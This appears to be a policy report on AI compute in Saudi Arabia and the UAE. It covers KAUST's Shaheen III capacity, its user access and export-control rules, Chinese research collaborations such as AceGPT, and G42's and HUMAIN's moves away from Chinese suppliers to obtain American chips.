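A TOP500 rank is a poor guide to a machine's value for AI. The ranking uses Linpack, which tests how fast a computer solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. Shaheen III's GPU section solved about eight million equations at 122.8 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second). Developers train AI models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which the same chips handle much faster. Also, many owners of large AI clusters never submit them to the list.

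Total processing performance (TPP) is closer to what matters for training. The calculation here assumes that the GPU in a GH200 has the same TPP as an H100, 15,832:

2,800 × 15,832 = 44,329,600 TPP, or about 44.3 million

With the full 2,816 chips the total is 44.6 million, a difference too small to matter.

A known model gives a better sense of scale. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's technical report put the full training run at 2.788 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one accelerator running for one hour. Shaheen III has 2,800 accelerators, each available for 24 hours a day:

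2,788,000 ÷ (2,800 × 24) ≈ 41 days

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links to other chips but the same peak speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so an hour on one is roughly comparable to an hour on a GH200. The estimate also assumes that KAUST would give the whole machine to one job, lose no time to faults and run its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's engineers had tuned their software to their own cluster of 2,048 chips, so another team would probably need longer. The total also leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs, and a developer starting from scratch would need to do similar work.

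The computing needed to train a model varies widely. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. That much work would occupy all of Shaheen III's chips for about 31 days. xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, was among the largest training efforts of its time, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Shaheen III would need about 14 years to do the same if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, a respectable rate for a large training run. The machine could train a good mid-sized model in a month or two, but it was already far too small to compete with the leading developers when KAUST received it.

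The standard for a large AI cluster had risen considerably since KAUST ordered its chips. In August 2023, the Financial Times compared the 3,000 chips KAUST expected with the 1,024 A100s that, by one estimate, OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in just over a month. Measured by TPP, Shaheen III is almost nine times as powerful as that cluster and could train GPT-3 in about four days. But even in 2023, 3,000 chips would have been about half a percent of the 550,000 H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship that year.

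KAUST is unlikely to give any single project the whole machine for 41 days. Its planned uses for Shaheen III include Arabic language models, a simulation of the air, sea and land of the Arabian Peninsula, an automated chemistry laboratory and research on rare diseases. A project with steady use of a tenth of the GPUs would need almost fourteen months to match DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours. An outsider who got an ordinary research account would therefore have access to far less computing power than the headline figure suggests. Who can get an account and how closely KAUST monitors users matter at least as much as the number of chips.

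### The machines behind Abu Dhabi's models

Abu Dhabi's two research institutions with prominent AI models have obtained their computing power in different ways. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-owned research centre, develops the Falcon family of open-weight models. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a graduate university devoted to AI.

The Technology Innovation Institute trained its first widely known model, Falcon-40B, on 384 A100s over about two months. The August 2023 Financial Times report includes this figure alongside a claim that the UAE had "secured access to" thousands of Nvidia chips, but the institute rented its A100s through Amazon's cloud service, according to its Falcon-40B documentation. It rented from Amazon again for the much larger Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, using up to 4,096 A100s and about 7 million GPU-hours.

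An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, a little under a third of an H100's. The Falcon-180B cluster had about 20.4 million TPP at its largest, almost half the total of KAUST's Shaheen III. At the same ratio, 7 million A100-hours would take Shaheen III about 33 days. So in 2023, without owning a comparable supercomputer, the institute had already completed a training run of roughly the size that Shaheen III would make possible two years later.

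Amazon could have supplied those A100s from any of several countries, so the Falcon figures are evidence of what the institute could afford to rent and should not go into a count of accelerators in the Gulf. The institute reported using 1,024 H100s for the main training run of Falcon 3, a family of smaller models from December 2024. It did not say whether it owned or rented them.

MBZUAI had machines on its own campus. Jysoo Lee's 2023 survey of Middle Eastern computing lists 25 Nvidia DGX-2 servers, 18 other DGX servers and 64 nodes with four A100s each at its supercomputing centre. A DGX-2 holds 16 V100s, the generation before the A100, and an ordinary DGX holds eight accelerators, so the total was 800 accelerators. If the unspecified DGX servers contained A100s, the machines had about 2.8 million TPP, roughly a sixteenth of Shaheen III's total. The university probably owned this equipment,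 although the survey does not say so. Since the list dates from September 2023, before the published licence requirement for the UAE, MBZUAI could probably have acquired all of it without a licence. The university may have far more now.

For larger work, MBZUAI has used a partner's computers. In August 2023 it released Jais, an Arabic and English model that is one of the UAE's best known, with the American chip designer Cerebras and a subsidiary of G42. They trained it on Condor Galaxy 1, a cluster of 64 Cerebras systems that G42 and Cerebras had set up in California, some 13,000 kilometres from MBZUAI's campus.

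| System | Accelerators | TPP, in millions | Basis of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST, Shaheen III | 2,800 GH200s | 44.3 | Owned since October 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon-40B | 384 A100s | 1.9 | Rented from Amazon |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon-180B | Up to 4,096 A100s | 20.4 | Rented from Amazon |
| Technology Innovation Institute, Falcon 3 | 1,024 H100s | 16.2 | Not stated |
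| MBZUAI campus, 2023 | 800, of mixed types | About 2.8 | Probably owned |

The other university machines in the 2023 survey were much smaller, and the survey lists no accelerators for them. New York University Abu Dhabi had a 300-node Dell system. King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, in eastern Saudi Arabia, had a 132-node cluster built partly from Huawei servers. Its peak speed was about a thousandth of that of Shaheen III's GPU section. So Saudi universities were buying Chinese as well as American computers, but a cluster of that size and type has little value for training large AI models.

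### Why a university bought before the state AI companies

KAUST was an early buyer mainly because it already ran a national supercomputer, Shaheen II, and needed to replace it. Shaheen II had 6,174 nodes with no accelerators, had served 1,467 users, and had dropped to 113th in the TOP500 by 2023. KAUST had the building, cooling and staff for a machine that drew up to 3.5 megawatts, and the replacement's GPU section draws about 2 megawatts.

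The university also supplied computing time to 157 users from 18 other Saudi organisations. In 2016 Aramco used Shaheen II to simulate millions of years of oil movement underground on a grid of a trillion cells, a program that no other computer in the kingdom could then run at full scale. KAUST's order for a bigger machine in September 2022 was therefore a routine replacement, placed two months before the release of ChatGPT, which made accelerators scarce. By the time of the Financial Times report, the chips in that order had become some of the most sought-after products in the world, and the purchase looked like part of an AI race.

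Saudi Arabia had no national AI company that could have placed the order instead, since HUMAIN did not exist until May 2025. In Abu Dhabi, the state-backed company G42 was already running its own AI clusters by 2023, which helps explain why MBZUAI could borrow a large machine instead of having to buy one.

State companies have since overtaken the universities. KAUST announced Shaheen III's ranking on 17 November 2025. Two days later, the US Commerce Department confirmed approving sales to G42 and HUMAIN of chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s for each company, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Each allotment has 12.5 times as many chips as Shaheen III, and a GB300 is considerably faster than a GH200. Even if the two chips were equally fast, either company could complete twelve training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's in the 41 days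 KAUST would need for one.

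## Chinese researchers at Gulf universities and what they can use

Chinese nationals made up about 20 percent of KAUST's students and 34 percent of its postdoctoral researchers in 2023, according to university figures that DW reported that October. The postdoctoral share matters more for computing, because postdoctoral researchers do much of the daily work in a laboratory. Both shares may have changed since, as students and postdoctoral researchers typically leave after a few years. DW also cited a study by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, which found that personal ties formed at KAUST had helped the university expand its cooperation with research organisations in mainland China.

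A Chinese student at KAUST has a university account and can apply for computer time like any other student, while a professor in Shenzhen needs a KAUST colleague to run the work or an account as an outside user. The best-documented collaboration between KAUST and researchers in China produced AceGPT, an Arabic language model.

### AceGPT

KAUST and its partners in Shenzhen released AceGPT in September 2023, two weeks after Abu Dhabi's Jais. *ALLaM* (2024), a paper on a later Arabic model, lists AceGPT and Jais as the most prominent models for the language. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists no Chinese institution among Jais's developers.

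AceGPT was mostly a Shenzhen project. *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) lists 20 authors, 15 from institutions in Shenzhen and five from KAUST. One of the three lead contributors was at KAUST, and the corresponding author was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Five of the six funding sources were Chinese, and the sixth was KAUST's research fund. KAUST graduate students helped judge the quality of the model's Arabic.

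The team started from the versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, which the American company Meta had released openly. It first trained the smaller version on another 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Arabic and English text, and the larger one on another 10 billion. It then trained both on sample questions and answers, including about 43,000 Arabic questions from Quora with answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Finally, the team used GPT-4 to compare pairs of answers, trained a second model to predict which answer GPT-4 would choose, and used those predictions to steer AceGPT towards answers that suited Arab culture.

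On one set of test questions, Arabic speakers preferred the larger version of AceGPT to the 13-billion-parameter Jais in 83 percent of comparisons. Against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, AceGPT won 16 percent of comparisons, lost 27 percent and tied the rest.

The first stage used 24 A100s and the later ones eight. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight per token:

6 × 7 billion × 30 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ operations

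6 × 13 billion × 10 billion ≈ 0.8 × 10²¹ operations

Twenty-four A100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need about eight days for the two together. All of Shaheen III could do the same work in about half an hour. The estimate leaves out the later stages and any failed attempts, but the project was clearly tiny by the standards of leading developers. The team cited limited computing resources as a reason for training on so little text.

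Huang and colleagues describe the A100s but do not say where they were. KAUST reportedly had at least 200 A100s in 2023, so it could easily have supplied them. The Shenzhen partners could also have used A100s bought before the 2022 controls, or rented some. AceGPT is therefore good evidence of a close research partnership, but not good evidence that Chinese researchers used restricted chips in Saudi Arabia.

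### What China gained

The AceGPT team published its code, data and models, so anyone in China or elsewhere could download them. The Shenzhen researchers also gained practical experience, although several had worked on Phoenix, a multilingual chatbot, earlier in 2023.

KAUST's more distinctive contribution was access to Arabic speakers and a Saudi partner. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data's project page, *AceGPT*, presents the model as a service that helps Chinese companies expanding into the Middle East adapt their software and hardware to the local market. The institute offers paid or shared access in several forms, including joint ventures. It also lists three papers at leading conferences and applications for national-level projects in China and Saudi Arabia. These commercial and diplomatic gains would have been much the same if all the A100s had been in Shenzhen.

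The institute planned versions with up to 70 billion weights by the end of 2024. These would have needed considerably more computing, and its project page doesn't list the hardware for them. But training a 70-billion-weight model on another 30 billion tokens would take about 1.3 × 10²² operations, or a little over three hours on all of Shaheen III. China has far more computing power than that at home, and the gain from AceGPT was mainly a better position in Arabic-language markets.

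### How a researcher uses Shaheen III

People normally use a supercomputer remotely, by sending it work over a network. KAUST can check that work at several stages.

*Shaheen III Access* (Hadri, 2025), a presentation by a member of KAUST's supercomputing laboratory, describes how projects get access to the CPU section of Shaheen III, the half without accelerators. A faculty member proposes a project, laboratory staff check that the software is ready to run at scale, scientists review the research, and a committee that meets monthly decides. Small trial projects need only the staff check and are open only to KAUST faculty. For researchers from elsewhere, their organisation must first sign KAUST's terms.

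Each person on the project then applies for an individual account. Users log in with a password and a one-time code, and may not share the account. The GPU section, which holds the GH200s, requires an extra step, according to KAUST's user guide *Shaheen III GPU*. Users first open a virtual desktop that KAUST hosts, in a browser, and connect to the supercomputer from there.

Next, the user writes a short script stating which program to run, how many GPUs it needs and for how long. Scheduling software queues the job and starts it when enough of the machine is free. The smallest allocation is one node with four GH200s. A user can have up to 64 GPUs, and anyone who wants more must justify the request and show that the program would make good use of them.

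Under that limit, 64 GPUs running day and night would take about five years to match DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. The default queue also stops each job after 24 hours, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU Partition* (2026), so a long training run must save its progress and queue again. A student could fine-tune a model or test an idea without attracting much attention, but training a large model would require a formal request, and a reviewer would see a project using a large share of the machine for weeks.

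When the job ends, the results are files on KAUST's encrypted storage. For a language model, the most valuable of these files contains the weights. A 13-billion-weight model stored in 16-bit numbers takes up about 26 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. Scientists routinely move much larger files, and KAUST recommends a standard research transfer service to Shaheen users with terabytes of data, including those off campus. The arrangements for the GPU section may be stricter, since a virtual desktop lets an administrator restrict copying.

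Weights, code, data and papers can therefore all leave Saudi Arabia, as can researchers and the skills they have learned, but the 2,800 chips stay in Thuwal. When a Chinese graduate goes home, China gains an experienced engineer but no more computing power, unless the graduate can still log in. Engineers who can keep thousands of accelerators working together are scarce, but a university machine with a 64-GPU limit gives few people much practice at that.

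### What US law controls

US export rules distinguish between using a chip and receiving the technology behind it. In the Export Administration Regulations, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as the design files for an accelerator. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS applies the term only where all six are present. A student who learns to submit jobs to a GH200 has learned only operation, one of the six.

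The rules on foreign nationals apply to technology and source code. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national, by showing a document or explaining it aloud, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The University of California's policy therefore covers information given to a foreign national within the US as well as goods sent overseas.

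The same principle applies abroad, where the transfer is called a deemed re-export. If an engineer servicing Shaheen III gave a Chinese postdoctoral researcher controlled design information about its chips, the law would generally treat this as a re-export to China, even though both people were in Saudi Arabia. BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so a researcher born in China who has since become Canadian counts as Canadian. The rules have exceptions, including some for regular employees.

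Running a job on the chip is not a release of this kind, because the user sees the results but not the chip's design. The chip also doesn't move. A Chinese student's use of Shaheen III is therefore not a deemed re-export of the chip. It can still be illegal if it breaks a condition of KAUST's export licence or supports a banned use such as weapons development. The November 2026 rule on remote access is a further control, and how it applies to Chinese universities is a separate question.

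The regulations do not cover published information. KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025) includes a question on how applicants will publish their results, with options that closely follow the wording of the US rule. They include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, and public websites. Sending a draft to co-authors or journal editors can also qualify, if the researcher intends to make the work public. AceGPT's open weights and paper easily fit these categories.

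A related exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share. It applies only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons. A laboratory can therefore discuss such results with Chinese members before the paper comes out. If a company sponsors the same project and requires secrecy, the laboratory must check whether the information is controlled before sharing it with them.

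On KAUST's form, researchers declare whether they have accepted a sponsor's proprietary information, limits on publication, or restrictions on participants' nationality. They also declare any military or intelligence purpose. The answers help KAUST judge whether the exclusion applies.

Neither exclusion covers hardware, so the accelerators used to train an openly published model need a licence to go to China even though the model does not. A university can therefore lawfully use controlled chips to produce research that is not controlled, and publish it for anyone to use, including in China. Under US law, this is an accepted drawback of open science.

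### KAUST's own limits

The rules at KAUST vary from one machine to another, and they have been stricter for newer chips.

KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage*, issued on 24 October 2024, covers Shaheen III's CPU section and the smaller Ibex cluster. It allows access for organisations and nationals from "Tier 1" and "Tier 3" countries, and China is in Tier 3. These tiers come from an older US rule on exports of high-performance computers and are unrelated to the country allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese nationality therefore did not in itself rule out access, which was still subject to screening and to the conditions of any export licence.

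KAUST checks individual users and their institutions against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with other lists of restricted parties. Several Chinese universities with military ties are on the Entity List, including Beihang University and Harbin Institute of Technology. KAUST refuses access to listed organisations, but may make an exception for those listed only as "unverified", meaning that US officials could not confirm their details. Its procedures also prohibit military, national security and intelligence work. Outside users need both screening and committee approval before they can use Ibex's GPUs.

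In June 2026, KAUST applied a much tighter rule to Orix, a set of 64 H100s and 64 H200s that it offers through a cloud service. KAUST's *Cloud Request on Orix* (2026) limits the chips to internal projects by full-time staff, students and postdoctoral researchers. It excludes projects with external collaborators, "whether formal or informal", and KAUST logs and monitors all use. The form has no question about citizenship, so a Chinese doctoral student at KAUST is apparently eligible, but a new project like AceGPT with partners in Shenzhen would not be, and neither would a project with partners at Stanford.

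The clearest published limit on access to Shaheen III's GPU section is geographical. KAUST restricts access while a user is travelling in a country in Country Group D:5, which includes China. The restriction applies equally to a Saudi professor at a conference in Beijing and a Chinese student visiting family, though it will affect Chinese users most often. The guide, which refers to a fuller access policy, contains no rule on users' nationality, but KAUST's BIS licence could.

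| KAUST system | Chinese nationals | Outside collaborators |
|---|---|---|
| Shaheen III, CPU section (2024 rules) | Admitted, subject to screening and licence conditions | Possible once their organisation has signed KAUST's terms |
| Ibex (2024 rules) | Admitted, subject to screening and licence conditions | GPUs only with committee approval and screening |
| Orix (2026 rules) | No stated restriction for KAUST members | Excluded |
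| Shaheen III, GPU section (2026 guide) | No nationality rule in the guide; access restricted during travel in D:5 countries | No rule in the guide |

KAUST has also created jobs to administer these limits. The duties in *Export Compliance Coordinator* (2026), a vacancy notice from April, include keeping screening and clearance records for users, supporting audits and documenting compliance incidents. Another KAUST notice, *Export Control Compliance Officer*, includes monitoring restrictions on personnel and publication, and reviewing visiting researchers. KAUST's *GPU/Export-Controlled Component Procurement Procedure* requires an export review when staff and students want to buy their own powerful GPU, even for a single workstation. Such arrangements are familiar at American universities, and Texas A&M University's *Technology Control Guidelines at TAMUQ* (2013) introduced a version for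 its campus in Qatar long before the chip controls.

These measures make misuse more difficult and easier to trace. They are weaker against an authorised user who runs a job for someone else that looks permitted, because login records show which account was used, not who will benefit. Reviewers are more likely to notice this if they compare a project's computing time with its published results. KAUST's 2024 procedures require progress reports at least every three months for the CPU section, which reviewers can use in that comparison.

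### Byrne's statement and what followed

Edward Byrne, who became KAUST's president in 2024, signalled that the university would give up its Chinese ties if they threatened its supply of American chips. According to GZERO Media, this fitted a wider Saudi pattern. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a Saudi state-backed investment company, had said that it would divest from China if asked to choose between China and the United States.

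Byrne's commitment was conditional, and KAUST made no immediate public break. Under the October 2024 procedures, issued within weeks of his remark, Chinese organisations and nationals could still use the CPU section and Ibex. In December, *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) followed up the AceGPT work, with authors from KAUST, the same Shenzhen institutions and three other Saudi universities. Much of the research could predate Byrne's arrival, so the paper shows only that the partners were still willing to publish together.

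The later changes concerned access to computers more than relations with China. By June 2025, applicants for the CPU section had to give the citizenship of every investigator, user and outside collaborator. The travel restriction and the Orix rules appeared in KAUST's 2026 documents, after it had taken over the GH200s. KAUST seems to be separating its best chips from its foreign partnerships more than cutting off China. That would be a sensible way to keep both the American hardware and the Chinese researchers who make up a third of its postdoctoral staff.

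### Openness and nationality

The first argument for leaving these collaborations alone is that they depend little on the controlled hardware. AceGPT needed only a few dozen older chips, and its results were public. If KAUST had refused to take part, the Shenzhen team could probably have built a similar model with less help from Arabic speakers. Saudi Arabia would have lost more, because KAUST researchers helped shape one of the two leading Arabic models. Excluding Chinese nationals from KAUST's machines altogether would disrupt laboratories that work on desalination, crops and clean combustion, to prevent a kind of misuse that nobody has documented there.

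Those who favour restrictions reply that researchers learn more than they publish, and that failed experiments, working habits and unpublished code can all be valuable to a developer in China. They also cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese student with no wish to help could therefore come under pressure that a Spanish student would not.

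That is a reason for care with sensitive projects, but nationality is a poor general test. The law applies to more than a billion people, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with intelligence, and Beijing can also recruit or pay people of other nationalities. The United States tried a broad approach in 2018, when its Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department ended it in 2022 after complaints that it had treated people with ties to China as suspects and discouraged scientists from working in the United States.

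Affiliation and use are closer to the risk than citizenship is. A Canadian employed by a Shenzhen laboratory could pass on the benefits of Shaheen III as easily as a Chinese citizen could, but a citizenship check would miss the Canadian. The Orix rules would catch both while admitting a Chinese doctoral student with a project of her own. They also shut out harmless partners, including American ones. KAUST could exclude fewer of them by reviewing outside collaborations individually and reserving the closest scrutiny for requests above the 64-GPU limit, where a single user's computing starts to matter.

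## G42: from Huawei partner to buyer of American chips

G42, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI company, decided in 2023 that it had to give up its Chinese ties to get American chips, whereas KAUST has tried to keep both its American chips and its Chinese researchers. G42 promised to remove Huawei's equipment, sold shares in Chinese companies and accepted $1.5 billion from Microsoft. Since July 2026 it has been able to buy American accelerators without an export licence. Most of the public evidence for its break with China comes from G42 itself, Microsoft, or US officials who favoured the arrangement.

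### Chinese equipment, American investors

G42 began in 2018 as a holding company for AI businesses. According to *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023), its chair and controlling shareholder is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. Its other investors have included Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. G42 is therefore very close to the government, though it is not a government agency. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, comes from China, studied in the United States and gave up his US citizenship to become an Emirati.

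G42's subsidiary Core42 runs the group's cloud business and rents computing power to customers. Anyone in China who used G42's accelerators remotely would probably do so through Core42.

Huawei supplied the infrastructure for G42's early operations. G42 also bought $100 million of ByteDance shares, according to the American news site The Blaze. ByteDance was worth at least $200 billion at the time, so the stake was at most 0.05% of the company, too small to give either side much influence over the other.

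G42 had a closer relationship with BGI, a Chinese genomics company. In 2020 the two companies set up a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi. That October the Associated Press reported that US officials had warned Nevada against using Chinese tests from the UAE. In March 2023 BIS put several BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List because it saw a significant risk that their genetic data would contribute to government surveillance.

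### Intelligence warnings and a letter from Congress

A New York Times article by Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong made American intelligence concerns about G42 widely known on 27 November 2023. According to Gordon's summary, the article reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies, and that the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. The article relied on anonymous officials, and the CIA report's conclusions are not public.

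Two days later, on stage at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Xiao said he had not finished reading the article. He said that G42 kept its American partners' data safe, but conceded that it lost "that type of control" once data or models reached its clients. Another G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, had told the New York Times that the company complied with all regulations and was working with Microsoft to replace a "legacy technology supplier" whose products included Chinese hardware.

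In a letter on 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. Ten of the 13 had a mainland Chinese city or Hong Kong in their names.

Much of the letter concerns Xiao's connections. Gallagher wrote that Xiao had held leadership posts at Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter, and was executive director of a Pegasus company in Beijing. He described DarkMatter as a G42 affiliate. He added that Xiao had a leadership role at MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university, which worked with Chinese universities subject to US export controls.

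Gallagher then described two ways these connections might benefit China. G42 could divert American hardware and software to its Chinese affiliates, or it could let Chinese partners use its computing power. BGI might use G42's systems to analyse genetic data, for example, and Huawei might obtain cloud computing that it could not easily buy.

The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), presents several of these points as findings of an investigation. The evidence was a mix of press reports and documents that the committee had reviewed but did not attach. Gallagher wrote of a "significant risk" of diversion but gave no example of an American chip or server that had reached China through G42. BIS did not put G42 on the Entity List, and thirty months later it exempted the company from chip licensing.

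G42 "categorically" denied the letter's claims about links to the Chinese government and its "military industrial complex", according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). It called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice in the technology industry. It also claimed that its strategy since 2022 had been to align fully with its American partners and not to deal with Chinese companies in advanced technology. That is hard to reconcile with Al Kaissi's statement, only weeks earlier, that G42 was still replacing Chinese hardware. G42 may have stopped making new deals in 2022 but kept using its old equipment.

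### The allegation about missile software

The most serious allegation came on 25 October 2025. The Financial Times' *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said* (2025) reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology had passed from G42 to Huawei, and that China had then used it to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and the PL-17.

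Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* reports, citing two of the newspaper's sources, that the technology G42 supplied included software to optimise the missiles' flight. US officials believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology. The UAE may not have broken any law.

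The evidence comes from anonymous people describing intelligence that remains secret. *Big Expose* (2025), an article on the Indian news site India.com, puts the number of sources at six, though it misnames one of the missiles. Because all six knew of the same intelligence, their accounts do not independently confirm it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, called the report unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), but still urged the administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE.

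G42's January 2024 denial was broad enough to cover such a transfer, but it came almost two years before the allegation appeared, so it did not address the details.

Within four weeks of the newspaper's report, the US government approved a large sale of chips to G42. Officials who could read the underlying intelligence may have found it unconvincing, or judged that G42 had since changed. They may also have had other reasons to approve the sale. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that Sheikh Tahnoun had earlier bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The approval is therefore only weak evidence that the allegation was false.

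The allegation concerns software, not American accelerators. It is still relevant to chips because, if true, it would imply poor judgement by G42, which would have given sensitive technology to Huawei, a company on the Entity List, without verifying its end use.

### Removing Huawei and selling the Chinese shares

In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would phase out its Chinese hardware suppliers, saying "we cannot work with both sides". Confino (2023), in *‘We cannot work with both sides’*, presented the decision as one that superpower rivalry was forcing on the superpowers' partners. Xiao similarly described it as a choice that a commercial company had to make.

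On 10 February 2024 Gallagher welcomed the news that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). He worded his statement cautiously, saying he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure". In June, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) still described G42 as in the process of giving up its ByteDance and BGI stakes, citing a Bloomberg report from April. G42 may have sold the stakes in stages, or one of the accounts may be loosely worded.

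Neither account names a buyer. If an unrelated investor bought the shares, G42's owners gave up their interest in ByteDance. If another fund under Sheikh Tahnoun's control bought them, G42 could truthfully say it had sold them, but its controlling shareholder would have kept much the same interest.

In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* quotes the New York Times' finding that the Biden administration had "largely orchestrated" the deal to counter China in the Gulf. According to FDD, officials had held up the investment until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks.

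The deal came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, its parties are the two companies, G42 and Microsoft. Microsoft (2024) says they drew it up in close consultation with both governments. It binds the companies to standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and the responsible use of AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Consultation gave both governments a say in the terms, but did not make either responsible for checking compliance.

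### Who checked

Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, made the clearest official statement about Huawei's removal. At a public event in June 2024, he called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a "positive development" because it offered an alternative to Huawei, Lim reported. He did not describe an inspection or give a date by which all Huawei equipment was gone, and no public audit has supplied that information.

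Such an audit would not be difficult in principle. An inspector could compare G42's equipment records with the hardware in its data centres and check the network for Huawei devices. Microsoft is the outsider best placed to have done this, because it has a seat on G42's board and joint infrastructure with the company. But a finding that G42 had broken its promises would endanger much of Microsoft's investment in the UAE, which Microsoft put at $15.2 billion in a November 2025 statement reproduced in UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*.

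After the Microsoft announcement, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a letter asking the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the judgements of US intelligence agencies, for a formal assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese state. The request suggests that the lawmakers did not think the share sale and the promises to Microsoft had settled the matter.

By January 2025 two leading members of the committee, the Republican John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, had accepted part of the administration's reasoning. Axios (2025) reported that they still had serious concerns about the deal but saw foreign demand for American technology as "an opportunity to pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit". On this view, the United States gains something even if a company keeps some ties to China, because a company that depends on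 American suppliers has more to lose by helping China.

### The plan to make G42 American

The July 2026 exemption for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the Federal Register notice, the two companies must apply again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. The exemption for UAE government agencies would not help them, because it excludes state-owned corporations.

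BIS did not define the term US company in the rule. In *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, the law firm interprets it as requiring a headquarters in the United States. Just Security reports that Emirati officials went further and promised that G42 would be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says only that G42 is considering selling some of its shares to Americans.

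G42 could move its headquarters to the United States and leave Sheikh Tahnoun in control. It could also sell most of its shares and let him keep control through special voting rights. Moving the headquarters would make it easier for American courts and regulators to obtain documents and question executives. A real change of control would go further, because another country's national security adviser would no longer decide which customers G42 accepts. Neither change would by itself reveal who uses the chips.

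Critics object that G42 received its exemption before becoming American. Just Security points out that the security conditions on earlier shipments lapsed when the licence requirement ended, and it found no visible Emirati concession on relations with China. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, Combs (2026) reports that Al Kaissi, who now runs Core42, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security.

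### HUMAIN's promise about Huawei

Unlike G42, HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company, had no long history of Chinese investment to unwind, because it was still in its first year when it applied for American chips. The crown prince chairs the company, according to the Milken Institute's *Tareq Amin*.

In an interview at an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2025, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said of buying equipment from Huawei, "I will never do that" (Bloomberg, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). The Japan Times (2025), which carried the same story, described this promise as one of several detailed guarantees that HUMAIN had given US officials. Their wording is not public, so it is unclear whether they cover equipment that a contractor or partner might bring in. The US approved chips for HUMAIN three weeks after the interview.

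HUMAIN's promise is easier to check than G42's, because any Huawei equipment in HUMAIN's new data centres would be a breach. It is also narrower, since it covers only purchases from Huawei. HUMAIN can still deal with other Chinese suppliers, investors and model developers, as it did when it commissioned a model from MiniMax.

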